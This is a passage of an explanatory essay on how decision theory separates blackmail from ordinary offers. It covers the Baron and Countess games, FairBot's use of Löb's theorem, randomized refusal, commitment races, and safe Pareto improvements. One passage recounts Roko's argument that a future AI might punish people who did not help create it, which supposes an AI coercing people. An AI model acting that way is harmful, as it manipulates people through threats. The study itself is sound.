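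Yudkowsky used this test in the 2013 thread. Armstrong had suggested a gentler blackmailer, who would return the letters in exchange for an evening's conversation. Yudkowsky said that this was still formal blackmail if publishing the letters would leave the blackmailer worse off, because he wouldn't bother if the target ignored such threats. Ellsberg had also thought that carrying out a threat normally leaves the threatener worse off, but he treated this as the threatener's problem, whereas Yudkowsky's target uses it to recognise a threat.

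Under this test, a mortgage lender who says "pay, or we'll repossess your house" isn't making a threat, because the lender would take the house anyway to recover the money. A commenter in a later discussion of threats warned that a borrower who treated this as a threat and ignored it would lose the house.

The cost test gives a stranger answer when a newspaper wants to buy the letters. Suppose the Baron tells the Countess that a tabloid has offered him $100,000 for them but that she can have them for $50,000. One participant in the 2013 collection thought most people would still call this blackmail. The cost test classifies it as an offer, since the Baron would make more money by selling to the tabloid. The participant thought this was the right result for game theory. The Countess should commit to refusing a blackmailer who would have to pay to publish the letters, but she gains nothing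 by refusing one whom a newspaper would pay.

The test can also give people a reason to change what they want. If the Baron made himself enjoy the Countess's humiliation, revealing the affair would no longer leave him worse off, and his threat would look like an offer. Supporters of the test therefore add the condition that nobody shaped the threatener's preferences to get the target to comply. The target must then know both what those preferences are and how the threatener came to have them.

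### The comparison with counterfactual mugging

In the comments under Armstrong's 2010 post, Nesov offered a definition that doesn't rely on a default. Someone is being blackmailed if they wish the situation weren't happening and their best action is whatever makes it least likely. A player who hands Omega the $100 in counterfactual mugging accepts a loss in the actual world to make another possible world better. Nesov thought that a blackmail victim who refuses also accepts a loss, but does so to make the actual situation less likely. The Baron is unlikely to threaten a Countess who would rather lose 100 than pay 10, so she will probably lose nothing.

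A critic replied that this also fits the blackmailer. A man who commits to setting off nuclear bombs if his victim refuses has chosen something terrible for himself to make refusal unlikely. Nesov answered that the blackmailer can also decide not to threaten anyone, so he controls how good the alternatives are as well as how likely they are, while the victim controls only how likely they are. The critic asked for a small worked model of the difference, but Nesov didn't supply one. His answer also relies on the option of making no threat, which is close to the default he was trying to do without.

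### Five cases

Armstrong's 2013 post has a companion story in which the Baron keeps finding new ways to profit from the Countess. She acquires the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron remembers seeing the right sandal in a shop and hurries to buy it, solely to resell it to her at a higher price.

*Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back for a large sum. If the couple happened to walk into a picture of something else, he may only be charging them to keep it private. Or he may wait in places where such couples meet. In the hardest version, photographers choose where to work without considering blackmail, but only those who happen to work in such places earn enough to stay in business.

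The table applies the tests to these cases, using the hardest version of the photographer.

| Case | Is refusing worse for the target than the default? | Does the target gain from being known to refuse? | Would the threatener act only to influence the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Baron's letters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The winged sandal | Yes, if the default is the sandal still in the shop | Yes, until he buys it | Yes |
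| The photographer | Yes, if the default is no photograph | Yes, if photographers know that couples never pay | No |
| The repossessed house | Yes, if the default is keeping the house without paying | No | No |
| Punishment for crime | Yes, if the default is unpunished crime | Yes, if the state would give up | Mostly yes |

Everyone can agree about the letters, but the sandal is harder to classify because the Baron meets all three tests if the story starts before he reaches the shop. The Countess would have bought the sandal herself, and he has no use for it. Armstrong gave Kennaway a variant in which the Baron already legally owns the sandal and has promised it to charity, but cancels the gift so that he can sell it to the Countess. The Baron is still the one changing what was going to happen. Kennaway denied that this was blackmail, since the Countess had never owned the sandal. He compared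 it to cornering a market and to several old trading offences that English law has dropped. Armstrong then raised the example of the car and its paint, and Kennaway said the dealer was simply breaking the contract.

In the hardest version of the photographer example, the reputation and cost tests give different answers. No photographer goes anywhere to extort money, so each is making an offer by the cost test. But these photographers would go out of business if couples never paid, so couples gain from being known to refuse, which makes it a threat by the reputation test. Market selection has favored photographers whose ordinary habits have the same effect as a threat. The rule against deliberately shaped preferences doesn't cover this case, because nobody shaped the photographers' preferences.

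Punishment causes the opposite difficulty. Prison costs the state money and harms the prisoner, and it is largely meant to deter crime. One commenter under Nesov's post defined blackmail by the two sides' payoffs, and another noticed that the definition included punishing criminals. The first wasn't sure that this was a problem, and suggested reserving the word "blackmail" for threats that social conventions don't approve. Others preferred to require that the punishment be unethical or the harm unprovoked. Similarly, a lender might seize a house as a warning to other borrowers, even if doing so costs more than the house is worth. By the cost test, the lender would then be making a threat.

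*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis from a website about risks of extreme suffering, classes punishment separately from extortion, as retaliation, which is harm that depends on the other side having done something harmful. It suggests that people accept retaliation because it makes the average person better off, and condemn extortion because it makes the average person worse off. This would also explain laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. If the default is what a complete egoist would do, such a law is technically extortion and the bystander at the pond who wants $1,000 for a rescue is only offering a trade, though most people would say the reverse. But an agent deciding whether to give in needs to know how its answer will affect the person making the demand, and it can't work that out from what benefits the average person.

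### Fair shares

Cunningham's second proposal in the 2013 thread treats blackmail as a dispute over how to divide the gains from a deal. Selling the object worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to the buyer creates a gain of £991, and an equal split would put the price at £504.50. The Baron's letters have the same structure if one measures gains from the outcome in which he reveals the affair and each of them loses 100. Keeping the secret then creates a gain of 200. They get 100 each if he keeps quiet for nothing, while a payment of 10 from her to him gives him 110 and leaves her 90.

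Cunningham thought that keeping quiet for nothing is a natural Schelling point, a solution people settle on because it stands out. The Baron's demand is greedy because he asks for more than that. A Countess who always insists on a fair share would refuse to pay, without needing a separate rule about blackmail.

The commenter wedrifid put the idea in terms of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave them both with nothing. In his view, people call something blackmail when they feel they should reject the split. Nesov found this account satisfactory because it let him restate his vague feeling that one shouldn't cooperate as a rejection in the ultimatum game. It also explained why the status quo seems to matter, since it often suggests what is fair.

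The account still needs a way to determine a fair split, and Yudkowsky said in the same thread that nobody had a general solution to that. Armstrong raised a further problem for cases where two agents can each build things the other would love or hate. Before they can divide any gains, they have to decide which of these things to count, and an agent that could build something the other would hate would want to count it.

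### Threats that nobody sends

When people do communicate, a simple candidate for the default is what would have happened if the other person had never contacted the target. Someone suggested this to Nesov in 2010. He objected that the decision to make contact followed from how the other person thinks, so it isn't clear how to reason about a world in which the same person decided otherwise. But most people would have little trouble imagining that the Baron never mentioned the letters.

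In acausal trade, two agents who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Suppose one agent mainly needs time and the other mainly needs space. If the first is in a universe with plenty of space and little time, it may use that space for the second agent's goals, expecting the second to do the equivalent for it elsewhere. In acausal extortion, one agent would do what another wants without having received a threat, because the first would predict that the second will otherwise harm something the first cares about.

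Neither case involves a message, so imagining that the other agent had never sent one changes nothing. Imagining that the other agent didn't exist can make a genuine offer look like a threat. The man who loves loud music is making a genuine offer when he asks for $10, but his neighbour might still be happier if the man had never moved in. Discounting later moves doesn't help either, because the agents don't take turns.

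The reputation test can still apply if the other agent predicts the target's response instead of relying on the target's reputation. An extortionist who predicted a refusal would have no reason to do harm, while a trader who predicted one would withhold a benefit. But to use the test, the target has to work out what an agent it has never observed would do if that agent expected a different response.

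Nesov cared about this case because of a July 2010 post by the LessWrong user Roko. Roko had argued that a future AI, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had foreseen it and done too little to help create it, and that expecting this punishment was supposed to make them help. Yudkowsky removed the post and banned discussion of it. In a comment that December, Nesov wrote that the one flaw he remembered in the argument depended on distinguishing blackmail from other bargaining, which he didn't know how to do formally. If an agent should act on its prediction that a distant partner will reward it, we need to explain why it shouldn't also act on its prediction that a distant extortionist will punish it. Nesov moved his remarks on blackmail from the comment to a separate post and asked readers to leave powerful AIs out of the discussion.

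One commenter replied that he might be having trouble because he wanted a definition that implied resisting blackmail is rational, and added, "I fear the universe is not so accomodating."

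## Agents that refuse threats

A simple argument for refusing threats does not require a general definition of a threat. A threatener who correctly predicts a refusal gains nothing by making the threat. If the Baron knows that the Countess would never pay, he has no reason to threaten her, so she keeps her money without having to refuse.

The agent must still refuse once a threat has been made, however. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) considered an agent that follows causal decision theory and can adopt policies. It would adopt a policy of refusing blackmailers to deter them. But once somebody did blackmail the agent, it would do better to drop the policy, and a blackmailer who foresaw this would go ahead. Supporters of logical decision theory answer that their agents would not want to drop it. Such an agent chooses as if it also set the Baron's prediction, so it still refuses when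 he produces the letters.

### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky later argued for refusing threats using a version of Armstrong's second game that he called the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player can cooperate, defect or press a button that gives both of them −100. The players are programs that can read each other's code, or politicians with a record of doing what they say. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a LessWrong post, quotes his argument that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock, because behaving like a rock is simple and takes few resources. He made one exception, for an opponent who wants to punish particular decision procedures and will accept a loss to do it.

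Armstrong's Baron gains nothing by threatening a rock that always defects, so the rock gets a payoff of 1, while a Countess who surrenders to his bomb gets 0. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers that help both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats.

In 2010 his critics complained that nobody could write an algorithm like this. Researchers now have one, at least for the prisoner's dilemma. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and FairBot, which is more flexible. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

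*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, to show that two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of P existed, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The formal system in which the programs search can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove P, so both programs find a proof of P and cooperate.

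The Countess could run FairBot against Armstrong's Baron. If he adopts copycat, he will do whatever she does, and the same reasoning gives her a proof that he will cooperate. She cooperates and they get 3 each. If he adopts nuclear blackmail, he never cooperates, so she finds no proof and defects, and he has to set off the bomb. A Baron who works out her replies before choosing a tactic will therefore choose copycat. FairBot gets this result without any concept of a threat, but only because this game has an action labelled "cooperate", so it would not help in haggling over a sandal.

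The 2025 post accepted the setup but disputed the conclusion. It described a threatener with a good reason to nuke an occasional rock, which is to keep the other victims obedient by showing them that turning into a rock won't save them. Such a threatener has become a kind of rock too, because it always plays Hawk, the aggressive move in the game of Chicken. The post asked whether an agent that follows logical decision theory should defect against it and get both players nuked, or do "the sensible thing" and cooperate.

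### Giving in some of the time

A third option is to surrender with some probability. Yudkowsky described it in a work of online fiction where children play the ultimatum game with twelve jellychips. A child who accepts six or more and refuses anything less gives the proposer a reason to offer six. But this child gets nothing when somebody offers five, even by honest mistake. In Yudkowsky's solution, the child accepts a 7:5 split with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 jellychips and would have done better to offer an equal split, while the child still gets five most of the time. For an 8:4 split, the child accepts with a probability below 6/8 by a slightly larger margin, so a greedier proposer expects even less.

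A LessWrong post from 2024 applied the same method to threats. The target works out a fair result, then gives in to anything worse just rarely enough that the other side would have preferred the fair result. In the post's example, a game of Chicken, a fair result is worth 2 to each driver, a driver who makes the other swerve gets 5, and a crash costs each of them 100. The target swerves 97% of the time against a driver committed to going straight, so that driver expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2. A target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs can't do this calculation, so the post recommends simply refusing.

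We can do the calculation for Armstrong's game by replacing his infinite loss with a payoff of −L for each player. Suppose the Countess refuses nuclear blackmail with probability q. The Baron gets 5 if she surrenders and −L if she refuses, and he could have had 3 by playing copycat. The threat is worse for him than mutual cooperation when

5(1 − q) − Lq < 3, or q > 2/(5 + L).

The threshold is 2/105, or about 1.9%, for L = 100 and about 13% for L = 10. It falls towards zero as L grows towards Armstrong's infinite loss. If the Countess refuses 2% of the time and L is 100, the Baron expects 2.9 from the threat. If he makes the threat anyway, she expects −2, compared with 0 if she always surrendered and −100 if she always refused.

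This protects her only if the Baron knows her policy and adjusts to it. If he believes she refuses just 1% of the time, he expects to gain 3.95 from the threat and makes it, and 2% of the time she refuses and they both lose 100. She must also know roughly how much he would lose if she refused, and he must believe that she will actually let chance decide.

The method works against greedy offers as well as threats. The randomizing Baron, for example, has no bomb but gets 4.2 by returning her cooperation only 40% of the time. If she cooperates with this plan slightly less than 62.5% of the time and defects otherwise, his expected payoff falls below 3. She can do this without deciding whether his plan is a threat, as long as she has decided that 3 each is fair.

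The calculation also gives a partial answer to the threatener who nukes rocks. If some of his victims always surrender and the rest, like rocks, always refuse, his policy becomes a net loss once about 2% of them refuse. This won't stop him if he has committed himself so firmly that losses no longer affect what he does.

### Repeated offers

Readers of the 2024 post found that a proposer who can try again can exploit the strategy. With twelve jellychips to split, the proposer could first offer one and keep eleven, which the target accepts with a probability slightly below 6/11. If the target refuses, the proposer offers two, then three, and so on. The target never ends up with more than a fair share and often gets much less.

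One suggested fix was for the target to ignore further unfair offers after refusing one. But then a proposer dividing ten dollars could start by demanding nine, which the target accepts about half the time, and offer an equal split after a refusal. On average, the proposer would get about seven dollars and the target three. The post's author replied that the target should always reject the first offer from such a proposer, explain the strategy, and warn that the next refusal will be final. Alternatively, the target can keep making counteroffers until the other side reaches its best offer, and only then decide at random whether to accept.

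The critic wasn't satisfied, because people sometimes have good reasons to improve an offer. A seller might walk away, learn that another buyer will pay less than expected, and come back with a lower price. A target who refuses to reopen negotiations would lose this deal, but the target can't always tell whether a better offer reflects new information or is a bargaining tactic.

### The threatener can also refuse to listen

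Everything so far depends on the Baron choosing his tactic in response to the Countess's policy. But she refuses to let her policy depend on his threat, and he could likewise refuse to let his tactic depend on her policy. If a target ignores threats to give threateners a reason to stop, a threatener could by the same logic ignore refusals to give targets a reason to give in. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), wrote that the most important misconception he was addressing was the belief that the other side will give its best reply to one's policy.

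DiGiovanni separates collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, such as the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on an outcome they would both prefer and only need a way to reach it. Programs that read each other's code can solve this. He points out that this doesn't require logical decision theory, since an agent that follows causal decision theory can also submit a conditional program. In a bargaining problem, such as Chicken, the players want different outcomes. The bombs turn Armstrong's game into a bargaining problem because the Baron would rather have 5 than settle for 3.

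Committing to a fair demand would still work if nearly all capable agents did it, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Two agents might share a decision theory and still model the situation differently or start with different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet. Experience would not necessarily lead them to bargain the same way, because the best way to bargain depends on the opponents one has faced. He expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and thinks hawkish demands will be uncommon because they are riskier, but he objects that people treat this as guaranteed.

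Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, reached a similar conclusion about updateless agents, which follow the plan that looked best before they learned anything about their situation. In Chicken, two such drivers can end up in a commitment race, because an opponent can exploit a driver who waits and watches. They will crash if each started out confident that the other would swerve. Even thinking about what the opponent might do can weaken a driver's position, so drivers are under pressure to commit before thinking very much.

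Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribed updatelessness. An updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it reacts to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still has to decide which future actions should depend on which information. There is no correct way to make that decision independently of one's beliefs about other agents, so agents with different initial beliefs can adopt plans that clash.

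Soto also questioned whether greater intelligence would remove the problem. Intelligence helps with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but an agent trying to beat a copy of itself gains nothing when both become smarter. Bargaining may be more like playing the copy, since smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at taking a larger share.

The symmetry may not be complete. Potential targets might cooperate to make threats unprofitable, for example by all refusing to pay ransomware gangs. But threateners could have advantages too, and the argument from prediction alone doesn't establish who would hold out longer.

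### Boulders

A similar objection begins with a boulder rolling towards a car. The driver should swerve, since the driver's policy can't affect the boulder. But if drivers swerve for boulders, a threatener has a reason to become as much like a boulder as possible, by disabling its own ability to predict or respond to anyone.

The 2024 post's author replied that the driver should consider why the boulder is there. Swerving for a boulder that came loose by itself doesn't cause more boulders to fall. If someone became a boulder because they expected drivers to swerve, swerving rewards them, and the driver should treat the boulder as a threat. Another commenter said that an agent who turns into a rock for one encounter and later benefits from it is still an agent. The same is true of an agent who sends a subordinate with no authority to negotiate, as companies do with customer service staff who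 can't grant refunds.

This answer works when the driver knows the boulder's history. But the driver may see only the boulder, just as the target of a blackmailer who has trained himself to enjoy revealing secrets may see only that he enjoys it. If most boulders are natural, a driver who can't tell a natural boulder from a threatener's should usually swerve, so a threatener can benefit by passing his boulder off as natural.

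### Schwarz's objection

Even if refusing is the best policy, it may be the wrong choice once a threat has arrived. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future threats. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because someone who refuses is less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't change that. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

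The advice depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose the Baron wrongly predicts the Countess's answer with probability e, and threatens her only if he expects her to pay. A Countess who would refuse loses 100 with probability e, while one who would pay loses 10 with probability 1 − e. Refusing is the better policy only if e is below 1/11, or about 9%. In Schwarz's example, if ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. At higher error rates, an agent that compared the two policies would pay the dollar. The disagreement remains even when errors are rarer than that, because a victim facing one of them still loses everything to save a dollar.

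Supporters of functional decision theory say their agents do better overall. Schwarz replies that this depends on which situations are compared. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, people known to refuse may do better because they face less blackmail, but someone could just as well set out to punish followers of functional decision theory. He also thinks the theory's reasoning leads to implausible advice in other cases. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory advised against children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing, so the theory tells him to have children.

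Schwarz would get the same protection by changing what the agent wants. A proud or vengeful person who would rather be ruined than submit has an ordinary reason to refuse, and blackmailers will leave that person alone too. Pruss's model of commitment is similar, since he treats committing as changing one's own utility function. In a later post, Schwarz accepted that a rational agent might bind itself in advance to an act it couldn't rationally choose when the time came. He denied that the agent then decides to act, because it is only carrying out a plan.

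The other half of Schwarz's criticism is technical. To evaluate refusal, the agent has to suppose that functional decision theory recommends refusing, even if it actually recommends paying. What the theory recommends is a mathematical fact, so the agent may have to suppose something mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement like that, including both that the blackmailer stays away and that he doesn't. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares didn't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and treated this as the theory's main open question. Commenters on the 2024 post asked for a version of logical decision theory from which they could derive its predictions about threats, but they didn't get one. FairBot has a precise definition and provable behaviour, but it is a single program for a particular kind of game.

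### Making failed threats less harmful

Some recent research leaves open who should give in and tries to limit the damage when neither side does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that are certain to leave every player better off. One method is disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions. Armstrong's Baron wouldn't want to make such a promise, because he gets 5 with the bombs and 3 without them.

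Another method uses a token game, in which the players only announce moves, having committed beforehand to act in the real game according to the result. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) constructs a token game with the same strategic structure as a version of Chicken, but each outcome is better for both players than the one it replaces. The players can bargain exactly as they would have in the original game, and if both insist on getting their way, the result is less bad than a crash.

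A player can also adopt a surrogate goal, which means caring about some harmless event as much as about the harm a threatener might otherwise cause. For example, the Countess might come to dread the burning of a worthless painting as much as a nuclear explosion. The Baron could then threaten the painting and get the same response, but if she refused, nobody would die. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) contrasts this with committing never to give in. A surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener or require anyone to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. But the Baron has to believe she cares about the painting, and she gives in to him as often as before.
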